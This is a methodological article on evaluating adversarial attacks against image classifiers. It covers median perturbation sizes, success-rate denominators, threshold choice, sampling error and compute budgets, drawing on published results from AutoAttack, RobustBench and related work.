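| Model | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
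| MNIST, provably robust training | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Small ImageNet images, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

(Logit pairing is a variant of adversarial training.)

The new attack was best or tied for best on every model, but its advantage varied widely. The Carlini–Wagner median was nearly three times as large as the new attack's on the adversarially trained MNIST network, but only 4% larger on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. DDN did better than Carlini–Wagner on the first four models and worse on the last two. A median therefore describes one attack on one model, and the ranking of attacks may not carry over to another model.

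Later attacks have lowered the measured median ℓ2 perturbation size for Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network. They reported a median above 5. Schott and colleagues reduced it to 1.4 with an attack that uses only the predicted labels, and Brendel and colleagues reduced it to 1.15.

Even that was probably not the true minimum. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) tested a later attack on an MNIST network with the same kind of training. The average ℓ2 size was 1.40 for Brendel–Bethge and 1.06 for the new attack with 100 restarts. These are means over successful attacks on correctly classified images, so they can't be compared with the medians above, but they show that Brendel–Bethge's perturbations were still much larger than necessary in that experiment.

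### What to do with failures

Evaluators who discard failures can make an attack look better for having failed. Without its failure, attack A has eight values, and its median falls from 0.5 to 0.45. (With an even number of values, most software averages the middle two, here 0.4 and 0.5. The smallest budget that breaks half of the eight inputs is 0.4.)

Leaving failures out distorts the median more as the number of failures grows. Suppose a third attack breaks only inputs 1 to 3, with the same perturbations as A, and fails on the rest. Its median over successes is 0.2, by far the best of the three, but its median is infinite when failures are counted.

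DeepFool's results on an undefended MNIST network show this effect. Rony and colleagues found that the attack succeeded on only 75.4% of the images. Its median perturbation size over all images was 2.29, which is about the 66th percentile of its successes, because half of all the images is about 66% of the images it succeeded on. A median over successes alone would have been smaller and made the attack look more effective. The mean over successes was 1.97.

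In *Back in Black*, Mahmood, Rathbun and their colleagues (2021) surveyed 20 black-box attacks and found that the papers on two of them, GeoDA and qFool, reported a median distance for a given number of queries but no success rate. They object that a median alone doesn't show what share of the perturbed images the model misclassifies, or the average distortion needed for a success.

The main objection holds completely if the evaluator drops failures, because a median of 0.2 could then come from an attack that breaks every input or from one that breaks a third of them. If failures count as infinite, a finite median means that the attack broke at least half of the inputs within that size, and an infinite median means that it failed on at least half. Schott and colleagues reported several infinite medians, including one for a single-step gradient attack on Madry's network, so readers could see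 at once that the attack was ineffective there.

The part of the objection that still stands concerns the harder half of the inputs. Attack A would still have a median of 0.5 if it had also failed on inputs 6, 7 and 8, although its share of successes would have dropped from eight ninths to five ninths. Cinà and colleagues make a similar point about larger budgets. Whether an attack keeps succeeding at those budgets helps to show whether its code is faulty or it is ineffective against the model, and the median does not include this information.

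The missing success rate matters little for some attacks. Brendel–Bethge starts from a misclassified image, so nearly every run also ends with one, and a bad run produces a large perturbation rather than a failure.

The remedy is to report one or two extra numbers. Reporting the share of failures next to the median, as Rony and colleagues did, addresses the objection about success. Adding quartiles shows much of how the attacks perform away from the median. The 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2 for attack A, and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 for attack B, so A is better on easy inputs and much worse on hard ones. Scionis and colleagues go further and draw the whole curve from 1,000 images for each model and norm, so readers can find any percentile.

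Sometimes an evaluator has to leave failed runs out of a median, because the quantity being measured exists only for successful perturbations. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how far ℓ1 attacks could change any single colour value and examined how the perturbations changed shape. In the typical case, the median of the largest change fell by 80% while the attack kept 97% of its successes. Failed runs can't be included in that median because they produce no adversarial perturbation to measure.

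The limit also changes which images the attack breaks, so the two medians describe different sets of images. When Shirian and colleagues measured perceptual difference, they checked for this by also comparing only the images on which both versions had succeeded. In the nine-input example, that means comparing inputs 1 to 8, where the median is 0.45 for A and 0.525 for B. Both medians now cover the same inputs, but the comparison leaves out B's success on input 9. Comparing common successes is therefore a useful supplement for studying the shape of perturbations, but a poor way to rank attacks by strength.

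### Inputs the model already gets wrong

Including inputs that the model misclassifies before any attack lowers the median, because each has a perturbation size of zero. Adding two such inputs to the nine in the table makes the median the sixth of eleven values, which lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4 for A and from 0.6 to 0.45 for B.

In general, if the model's clean accuracy is a, the median over all inputs is the percentile

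(a − 0.5) / a

of the inputs it classifies correctly. At a clean accuracy of 80%, the zeros make up the lowest fifth of the list, so the attack has to break only another 30% of all inputs to reach the halfway point. Those are 30 out of every 80 correctly classified inputs, and the median is their 37.5th percentile. At 60% it is about the 17th percentile. At 50% or below, the median is zero whatever the attack does.

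When two attacks run on the same model and inputs, both lists contain the same zeros for inputs the model already misclassifies, so neither attack gains an unfair advantage. The zeros still shift the comparison towards easier inputs, which can change which attack has the smaller median if their curves cross. The zeros matter more when comparing models, because adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy. One model might then have a smaller median because it makes more mistakes on unperturbed inputs, not because its correct predictions are easier to overturn.

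In *ROBIC*, Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure that separates the two. Their half-distortion is the perturbation size that halves a model's clean accuracy, for example from 80% to 40%. This equals the median perturbation size over correctly classified inputs, with failed attacks counted as infinite. They measure size as the root mean square change on the 0-to-255 scale, so a half-distortion of 2 is as large as changing every pixel value by 2.

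They also found that the curves they examined had nearly the same shape, an exponential decline:

η(D) = η(0) · 2^(−D / D½)

Here η(D) is the accuracy at perturbation size D and D½ is the half-distortion. On average, this formula explained 99% of the variation in the measured curves. Solving η(D) = 0.5 also gives an estimate of each model's ordinary median, D½ · log₂(2η(0)). The last column below contains these estimates. The other figures are measurements Maho and colleagues made with a white-box attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

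| Network | Clean accuracy | Half-distortion | Estimated median, clean errors as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.8% | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 80.5% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 60.8% | 2.56 | 0.72 |

AlexNet is much older and less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50. It is more robust by half-distortion, but its estimated median is only about a third of the ordinary ResNet-50's. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 beats the ordinary one by a factor of 17 on half-distortion and 7 on the estimated median. The choice of measure can thus change both the order of the models and the size of the gaps between them.

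One weakness of half-distortion is that it is measured on a different set of images for each model. AlexNet's value is computed from the 57% of photographs it classifies correctly, which are presumably the easier ones. Restricting the comparison to images that every model classifies correctly would fix this, but the test set would be smaller and easier.

The exponential shape isn't universal either. Madry's MNIST network falls to half its clean accuracy at an ℓ∞ size of about 0.34, so the formula predicts 54% accuracy at 0.3, but Schott and colleagues measured 88%. Maho and colleagues studied a different norm and dataset, but this mismatch is still a good reason to read the half-distortion directly off the measured curve.

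Papers differ in whether they include images that the network misclassifies without an attack, and sometimes the rule varies within one paper. Rony and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images on ImageNet, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they used the first 1,000 test images, including any the network misclassified. Their basic CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 85.5%. If its errors counted as perturbations of size zero, the reported medians were at about the 42nd percentile of perturbation sizes for the correctly classified images. To interpret a median, a reader needs to know both the clean accuracy and how clean errors were counted.

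### How precise is a median from 1,000 images?

A different random sample of test images would give a somewhat different median. A confidence interval for the median can be computed by counting, without assuming anything about how perturbation sizes are distributed.

Let M be the median over the whole population from which the images come. Each randomly drawn image has an even chance of a perturbation size below M, so the number of sampled images below M behaves like the number of heads in n coin tosses. That number has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, and in 95% of samples it lies within about

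n/2 ± 1.96 · √n/2

For n = 1,000 this is 500 ± 31. The evaluator sorts the sizes, including zeros and failures, and takes roughly the 469th and the 532nd as the ends of the interval. The upper rank is one higher than the formula suggests because the interval has to reach the first value above M. If the upper rank falls among the failures, the interval has no upper end.

For nine inputs, the interval runs from the second value to the eighth, which is 0.2 to 1.5 for attack A and 0.35 to 0.8 for attack B. Nine inputs therefore give only a very rough estimate of either median.

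How wide the interval is in units of perturbation size depends on how steep the robustness curve is near its midpoint. For a model with the exponential curve that Maho and colleagues observed, and with the median taken over correctly classified inputs, the intervals would be about as follows:

| Inputs | Ranks | Interval relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40th to 61st | −26% to +36% |
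| 1,000 | 469th to 532nd | −9% to +10% |
| 10,000 | 4,902nd to 5,099th | −3% to +3% |

A curve that falls off a cliff near its midpoint, like that of Madry's network under ℓ∞, would give a much narrower interval.

With 1,000 images, differences of a few percent between medians from separate samples mean little. The medians of 0.75, 0.73 and 0.72 that Brendel and colleagues found on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network would all fit in one such interval. The gap between 3.24 and 1.15 on the MNIST network is far too large to be sampling error.

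When both attacks run on the same images, separate intervals for the two medians are wider than necessary for comparing them. An image that is hard for one attack is usually hard for the other, so a sample with many hard images raises both medians. A paired bootstrap accounts for this by keeping each image's two perturbation sizes together. The evaluator draws 1,000 images from the test set with replacement and calculates the difference between the two medians. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form an interval for the true difference. If the interval excludes zero, the observed difference is unlikely to be due to which images happened to be in the test set. This method requires both perturbation sizes for every image, so it cannot be used with only the medians from published tables.

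These intervals do not account for an attack's failure to find smaller perturbations. Testing ten times as many images would have narrowed the interval around the Carlini–Wagner result of 3.24 on the MNIST network, but the network's true median would still have been at most about 1.15.

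## Choosing a threshold and reporting the success rate

To get a success rate instead of a median, the evaluator fixes a perturbation budget ε (the threshold) and measures the fraction of inputs that the attack breaks within it. Papers on fixed-budget attacks usually report this number, and leaderboards of defended models are based on it.

### What the rate is a share of

Cinà and colleagues define the attack success rate over all test inputs:

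ASR(ε) = (number of test inputs with d(x) ≤ ε) / (number of test inputs)

Inputs that the model misclassifies before any attack have d(x) = 0, so they count as successes at every budget.

Other papers attack only the inputs that the model classifies correctly and divide the number of successful attacks by the number of those inputs. Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly, a clean accuracy of 95%, and still classifies 570 correctly under attack, a robust accuracy of 57%. The attack caused the model to misclassify 380 images, and it had already misclassified another 50 without the attack.

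| Successes | Divided by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 380 broken + 50 wrong from the start | all 1,000 images | 43% |
| 380 broken | the 950 classified correctly | 40% |
| 380 broken | all 1,000 images | 38% |

With clean accuracy a and robust accuracy r, the first rate is 1 − r and the second is 1 − r/a, so readers who know the clean accuracy can convert between them. Carlini and colleagues mention a further variant, in which an attack succeeds whenever it changes the model's prediction, whatever the true class. The 50 initial errors then count only if the attack changes their predictions, including to the correct class. In this example the rate would lie between 38% and 43%.

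The choice of denominator matters more for less accurate models. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reports a clean accuracy of 63.4% and a robust accuracy of 27.6% for a defended ImageNet network. The success rate is 72.4% of all images, but 56.5% of the images the network classified correctly before the attack.

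The success rate over all images and the success rate over correctly classified images rank attacks the same way on one model and one set of inputs, but they can rank models differently. Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04% for Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and 80.89% and 43.48% for a network by Pang and colleagues. Over all images, AutoAttack succeeded slightly less often on Madry's network (56.0% against 56.5%). Over correctly classified images, it succeeded less often on Pang's (46.2% against 49.5%). Papers should therefore report the denominator and the clean accuracy with any success rate. Robust accuracy avoids the problem because its denominator is always the whole test set.

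### Why evaluators fix a threshold

Stating a perturbation budget makes a claim of robustness testable. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence needs a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since a large enough change fools every model. If a paper says that its model withstands ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5, an adversarial example of size 1.4 contradicts the claim, but one of size 1.6 does not.

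A fixed threshold also produces one number per model, which makes models easy to rank. It saves computation too, because the evaluator can stop attacking an image once a perturbation within the threshold succeeds.

AutoAttack uses this saving. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune anything for a new model:

| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
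| APGD with cross-entropy | follows the gradient towards any error | one run of 100 steps |
| APGD with the DLR loss | follows the gradient towards each of nine wrong classes | nine runs of 100 steps |
| FAB, Croce and Hein's boundary attack | looks for the smallest perturbation towards each of nine wrong classes | nine runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | tries random changes, using only the model's scores | one run of 5,000 queries |

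The attacks run in this order, each on the images that have survived so far. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) for networks on which cross-entropy fails. If someone multiplies all of a network's class scores by 1,000, its predictions stay the same, but it now looks so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. The DLR loss divides the margin by another difference between scores, so the multiplication cancels out:

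DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − largest other score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. (AutoAttack uses a targeted version with a slightly different denominator.) On one CIFAR-10 network whose gradients vanished in this way, APGD reduced accuracy to 79.67% with cross-entropy and to 41.16% with the DLR loss.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in every case but one. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. In the exception, the original evaluation used 180 restarts of 200 steps each and gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's.

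Individual attacks sometimes failed completely. On one network, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy, while APGD with the DLR loss left 0%. Choosing the wrong attack can therefore distort a success rate far more than a small change in the threshold would.

### RobustBench and the usual budgets

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, still calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness.

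RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that solve an optimisation problem for every prediction. These designs often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust, so AutoAttack's success rate would be a poor measure of its robustness.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness on models that meet these conditions. One warning sign is a black-box attack that beats the white-box attacks, which should have the advantage. The software raises a flag when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added the flag because of one model whose paper had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced it to 7.40%. When any other attack does better than AutoAttack, the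 leaderboard shows that result in a separate column.

The usual budgets, with brightness on the 0-to-1 scale, are as follows:

| Dataset | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

RobustBench introduced leaderboards for the two ℓ∞ budgets and for the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10. For MNIST, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 0.3.

Budgets in different norms are not equally strict. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each by 2.3/255. Changing every value by the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 1.74, about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget. A model's robust accuracies at these two standard budgets therefore do not show whether it resists one type of perturbation better than the other.

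Croce and colleagues took their thresholds from earlier papers. These thresholds are meant to be small enough that no perturbation within the budget changes an image's true class. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, reply that they know of no paper that justifies the particular values. Both can be right, because preserving the true class sets an upper limit on the threshold but doesn't determine which smaller value to use.

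In *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021) judged ℓ∞ perturbations of 16/255 on CIFAR-10 barely detectable and found the class hard to recognise at 30/255. Thresholds of 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255 all fall below these limits, so the limits alone don't determine which one to use.

### Thresholds that are too large or too small

In the nine-input example from the previous section, attack A leads B by 5/9 to 4/9 at a budget of 0.5. The difference is input 5, which only A breaks within that budget. At 0.7, B leads by 7/9 to 5/9 because it breaks inputs 6 and 7 and A does not.

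In general, an input affects the comparison only if one attack succeeds on it within the threshold and the other does not. Few inputs meet this condition when the threshold is very small, because both attacks fail on almost all of them, or when it is very large, because both almost always succeed. The success rates of good and mediocre attacks then bunch together near 0% or 100%, which is called saturation.

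When nearly every attack succeeds, success rates can hide large differences between attacks. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a review of black-box attacks, compared transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds an adversarial example on their own model and then sends it to the target. With a large enough budget, nearly all these attacks succeeded on almost 100% of inputs against ordinary models. Halving the ℓ∞ budget from 16/255 to 8/255 could bring success rates below 60%. At 16/255 against an adversarially trained model, the best and worst attacks were about 30 percentage points apart, and targeted attacks showed a similar spread.

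An evaluator can avoid saturation by lowering the threshold, choosing a more robust model or requiring the attack to produce a particular wrong class. Choosing a more robust model lets the evaluator keep the usual budget. One hard test is not enough, because the attack that did well in most of Suya and colleagues' hard settings did worse than two others on another defended model.

### A threshold set by the best attack

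Brendel and colleagues set each model's ℓ∞ threshold so that accuracy under the best attack was near 50%. Differences between attacks are easier to see there than where accuracy saturates, close to zero or to its clean value. The table shows the accuracies they measured on 1,000 images with untargeted attacks. The middle column is for PGD with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each step.

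| Model | ε | PGD | PGD with Adam | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.33 | 60.1% | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| MNIST, provably robust training | 0.15 | 76.5% | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 0.1 | 32.1% | 31.3% | 31.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.03 | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| Small ImageNet images, logit pairing | 0.0015 | 53.3% | 53.5% | 42.5% |
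| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.0006 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 37.0% |

The thresholds met the 50% target only approximately, as the best attack left between 31% and 70% of images unbroken. They still separated the attacks on the undefended ResNet-50, where the new attack was 13 points better than the next best. At the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, which is 26 times larger than the threshold used for that model, all three attacks would almost certainly have broken nearly every image.

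In one of their targeted comparisons, the threshold was so large that the result is little help in judging which attack is better. For the logit-pairing model they used ε = 0.04, and the three attacks reduced accuracy to 1.5%, 0.6% and 0.9%. This was the only model on which the new attack did not come first under ℓ∞, and it trailed the best attack by three images out of 1,000.

Setting thresholds in this way makes results harder to compare. Brendel and colleagues chose each ε to bring accuracy to roughly the same level, so readers cannot rank the models by the accuracies in the table. Only the thresholds, which differ by a factor of 550, give an idea of how robust each model is. The choice of ε also depends on the best attack available at the time. If someone later finds a stronger attack and follows the same rule, they will choose a smaller ε. To get success rates comparable with the earlier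 ones, they would have to reuse the old threshold, even if accuracy there is now well below 50%.

The two smallest thresholds are both less than half a brightness step, so if the original pixels are whole steps, rounding the perturbed image removes the perturbation. These thresholds are useful for comparing attacks on the model's numerical input, but an ordinary image file couldn't store changes this small.

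A threshold near 50% accuracy is therefore useful for comparing attacks on one model, while a standard budget is better for making claims about the model or comparing results with other papers. An evaluator can report both. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, ran AutoAttack at several ℓ∞ budgets on 1,024 images per model.

It also helps to choose the thresholds before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone could report only the success rate at the threshold that favors their attack. In the nine-input example, that threshold would be 0.5 for attack A and 0.7 for attack B, and both reports would be accurate.

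### How often the ranking changes

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed plotting the whole curve to separate the analysis of robustness from the choice of threshold and norm. A year later, Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine learning conferences. Twelve gave results for a single threshold, five for a few, and only five for the full range.

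Risse and colleagues then measured how the choice affects rankings. They attacked small CIFAR-10 networks from earlier papers with PGD, using the full test set. The table gives the share of all test images that each network got wrong under attack, with its rank in brackets.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38% (1) | 68% (3) | 92% (4) |
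| Robust loss | 43% (3) | 57% (1) | 73% (1) |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 42% (2) | 63% (2) | 84% (2) |
| Wide margins for several norms | 54% (4) | 74% (4) | 91% (3) |

The network with adversarial training falls from first place to last. Its final drop, from third to fourth, comes from a difference of one percentage point. The change between 1/255 and 4/255 is much larger, from 5 points ahead of the network trained with a robust loss to 11 points behind it. An undefended network was wrong on 60%, 99% and 100% of the images at the three thresholds, so its error rate was already saturated at the two larger ones.

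Risse and colleagues also proved that such reversals can occur between any two sets of thresholds with no value in common. They can construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every threshold in one set and the second is more robust at every threshold in the other. In their simplest example, the first classifier's boundary is close to half of the points and far from the rest, while the second's is at a medium distance from all of them. At a threshold of ε, the first gets half the points wrong and the second gets none wrong. At 2ε, the first still gets half wrong, but the second gets them all wrong.

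Training can produce a similar pattern. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, Risse and colleagues found curves whose slope changed at about 0.1, the budget used in training. The curve for Madry's MNIST network is a more extreme case, falling steeply just beyond 0.3. RobustBench deliberately tests models at the budget they were trained for, which is a fair test of what their developers claim. But a model whose training moved the boundary just past that budget will score well, even if it is no more robust to slightly larger changes.

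The ranking of larger and more recent models also changes with the budget. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets on 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models. Under ℓ2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two.

They don't report how many pairs of curves crossed, but these figures give a minimum. A model that moves five places must change order with at least five others. Ignoring ties, at least 43 of the 190 CIFAR-10 pairs must therefore have crossed under ℓ2, and at least 10 of the 45 ImageNet pairs under ℓ∞.

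Crossings above the usual budget seem to be much rarer, at least under ℓ∞. Scionis and colleagues show two pairs of models that reverse order only above that budget, one under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and the other under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, which is the only such ℓ∞ case they observed. So most of the reordering under ℓ∞ must involve smaller budgets, where clean accuracy has more influence on the ranking.

A model with a large lead at the usual budget can be less robust at larger ones. In the ℓ2 pair, one model keeps 71.1% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and the other 58.9%, but the second is more robust at larger budgets. The same reversal occurs in the ℓ∞ pair, where the accuracies at 4/255 are 53.9% and 45.2%. Another CIFAR-10 model ranks 14th of 20 at the usual ℓ2 budget but third on a score computed from the whole curve.

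Some changes in rank are less meaningful. Three of the ImageNet models have robust accuracies of 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0% at the usual ℓ∞ budget. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 images per model, so the first and third differ by only nine images, and a different sample could easily reverse their order.

### Sampling error

If the test images are a random sample, the 95% interval for a success rate p measured on n images is approximately

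p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% with 1,000 images, this is about ±3 percentage points.

| Images | Success rate of 50% | Success rate of 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±0.6 points |

The n in the formula is the number of images in the rate's denominator. Croce and Hein used 1,000 images for the ImageNet network with 63.4% clean accuracy. The success rate over all 1,000 is 72.4%, with an interval of ±2.8 points. Over the 634 images that the network classified correctly, the rate is 56.5%, with an interval of ±3.9 points.

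The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where it gives an interval of almost no width. If an attack succeeds on all n images tested, its failure rate in the wider population could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 images.

When two attacks run on the same images, the evaluator can compare them more precisely by counting only the images on which their outcomes differ. Let b be the number that only the first attack breaks and c the number that only the second breaks. The difference between the success rates is (b − c)/n, and its 95% interval is approximately

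(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the first attack breaks 520 of 1,000 images and the second breaks 500. If the first breaks every image that the second does, plus 20 more, the difference is 2 ± 0.9 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. If instead the first breaks 120 images that the second misses, and the second breaks 100 that the first misses, the difference is 2 ± 2.9 points and could easily be due to chance. The success rates are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the outcome for each image to know which case applies.

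On heavily tested models, the differences between leading attacks can be tiny. Croce and colleagues report that the best and second-best attacks on Madry's CIFAR-10 network differed by 0.03 points of robust accuracy, or three of the 10,000 test images. The second- and third-best differed by 0.04 points, or four images. The lower number is a tighter bound on robust accuracy for those test images, but it is very weak evidence that one attack is better in general. Even if the two best attacks disagreed on only those three images, all three would favor the same attack one time in four if each were decided by a coin toss.

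Testing more images on the same network would make this comparison more precise, but the result would still apply to only that network. Croce and colleagues recommend comparing attacks on many models, partly because researchers have tested attacks on Madry's network so often that some attacks may be overfitted to it.

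## Giving competing attacks the same iterations, model passes or time

Most attacks find smaller perturbations or break more inputs when they run longer, so a comparison between two attacks is fair only if both had similar resources. The winner can depend on whether the evaluator measures those resources in iterations, model passes or time.

### Four units of cost

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out | Whom it suits |
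|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | steps of the attack's main loop | how much work each step takes | someone comparing settings of one attack |
| Model passes | forward and backward runs of the model | work outside the model | someone comparing white-box attacks across machines |
| Queries | inputs sent to a model whose internals the attacker can't see | work on the attacker's own computer | someone attacking or defending an online service |
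| Elapsed time | seconds from start to finish | nothing, but it depends on the machine, the code and the batch size | someone with one machine and a deadline |

A forward pass computes the model's scores for an image, and a backward pass computes a gradient. In training, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass because it also computes gradients for the model's parameters. An attack needs only the gradient for the image, so its forward and backward passes should take about the same amount of computation.

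The timings that Cinà and colleagues recorded for AttackBench suggest that adding forward and backward passes together is reasonable, at least on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. On that network, DDN took 262 seconds to make 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes. FAB took 270 seconds for almost the same total, with 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes.

Some papers count only gradients. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues do so because gradients take a lot of computation and their number doesn't depend on the hardware. But this count understates the computation used by an attack that relies mostly on forward passes. In AttackBench, the ℓ0 attack VFGA made 768 forward and 36 backward passes per image on an adversarially trained network, while another ℓ0 attack, σ-zero, made 999 of each. σ-zero computed 28 times as many gradients as VFGA but took less than three times as long.

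### Equal iterations, unequal passes

The table shows how many passes an attack makes in 100 iterations and how many iterations it could complete with 2,000 passes per image.

| Work per iteration | Passes in 100 iterations | Iterations within 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| one forward and one backward pass | 200 | 1,000 |
| one forward and two backward passes | 300 | 666 |
| one forward and one backward pass, in five runs from different starting points | 1,000 | 200 per run |
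| one forward pass and one backward pass for each of ten classes | 1,100 | 181 |

If all four attacks ran for 100 iterations, the last would use more than five times as many model passes as the first. If each were limited to 2,000 passes, the last would run for less than a fifth as many iterations as the first.

An attack may use two backward passes if its code computes the gradients of two class scores separately and then subtracts them, although a single backward pass through the difference between the scores gives the same result. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran several attacks for 1,000 iterations on MNIST, which has ten classes, DDN computed 1,000 gradients per image and FAB computed 10,000.

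### The case for elapsed time

Papers on transfer attacks usually give every attack the same number of iterations, often 10 for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues found no such standard for targeted attacks, so they started from 40, the number used in one of the few papers that had tested such attacks. They consider any such number arbitrary. A real attacker wants the highest success rate that the available time and hardware allow, so they have no reason to stop after 40 iterations.

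They tested how much this matters by comparing 11 transfer attacks whose running times vary widely. All 11 take the same kind of steps as PGD and differ in how they smooth the gradient or vary the image before computing it. The attacks used gradients from four networks available to the attacker and tried to make a fifth network, DenseNet201, predict a particular wrong class. The test set was 100 ImageNet photographs, and the ℓ∞ budget was 16/255.

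Suya and colleagues ran the attacks for 100 iterations, then ran them again for 30 minutes per batch of five images, so each attack took ten hours to process the 100 photographs in the timed runs. The batches were small because some attacks needed a lot of memory. They measured success on the target after every iteration. All the attacks ran on Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards, one job at a time so that other programs couldn't slow them down.

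Most attacks were still improving after 40 iterations. After the same number of iterations, MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random changes to the input, did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, which uses gradients from different regions of the image. It still did slightly worse after 100 iterations. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast, so it did better when both attacks ran for 30 minutes.

MIDI-FGSM and Admix-FGSM, which mixes parts of other images into the input, performed similarly at equal iterations, but MIDI-FGSM did much better in equal time. With a longer run, MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it reached that level before Admix-FGSM had finished 40 iterations. SMIMI-FGSM, which adds momentum to SMI-FGSM, gained less from a longer run. Its success rate rose from about 75% to about 85%.

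Suya and colleagues conclude that evaluators should run attacks until the success rate levels off, and should equalise a measure of computation such as running time instead of the number of iterations. Their experiment is good evidence against equalising iterations, but weaker evidence for preferring time to passes, because they didn't compare the attacks at equal passes. If SMI-FGSM was slower because it computed more gradients per step, which seems likely, counting passes would have revealed the same imbalance. They chose total running time because the time each component of an attack takes varies between machines, but acknowledge that both approaches have limitations.

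The ranking of MIDI-FGSM and SMI-FGSM is also less certain than the benefit of longer runs. With only 100 photographs, chance could easily explain a small difference between two attacks, but not a rise from under 20% to nearly 80%.

The ranking of attacks that query the target can depend on whether the evaluator counts queries or time. Suya and colleagues compared two such attacks, BayesOpt and RayS, which receive only the predicted label. BayesOpt chooses each query using a statistical model of the target's outputs, and this becomes very slow as the number of queries grows. RayS uses a search that takes much less computation. Against the Inception v3 network, BayesOpt had the higher success rate for a given number of queries, up to its limit of 1,000, but RayS had a much higher success rate for a given amount of local running time.

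An attacker who pays for each query, or worries that many queries will attract attention, would prefer BayesOpt. RayS would suit an attacker who can query freely, for instance because the model runs in encrypted form on their own computer. There was no such trade-off between queries and time when the attacker could see the probabilities of all classes, because Square Attack beat a version of BayesOpt on both.

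### The case for counting passes

AttackBench allows 2,000 passes per image, exactly enough for the 1,000 steps that many papers use if each step takes one forward and one backward pass. To enforce the limit without changing the attack's code, Cinà and colleagues put the model inside a wrapper that counts the passes for each image. After 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running without an error but gets no further information. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found, in case the attack returns a worse one.

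The main advantage of counting passes is that the count doesn't depend on the machine. Someone with different hardware can run a new attack under the same limit and add it to the comparison without rerunning the old ones. Cinà and colleagues point out that running times from different machines would not be comparable.

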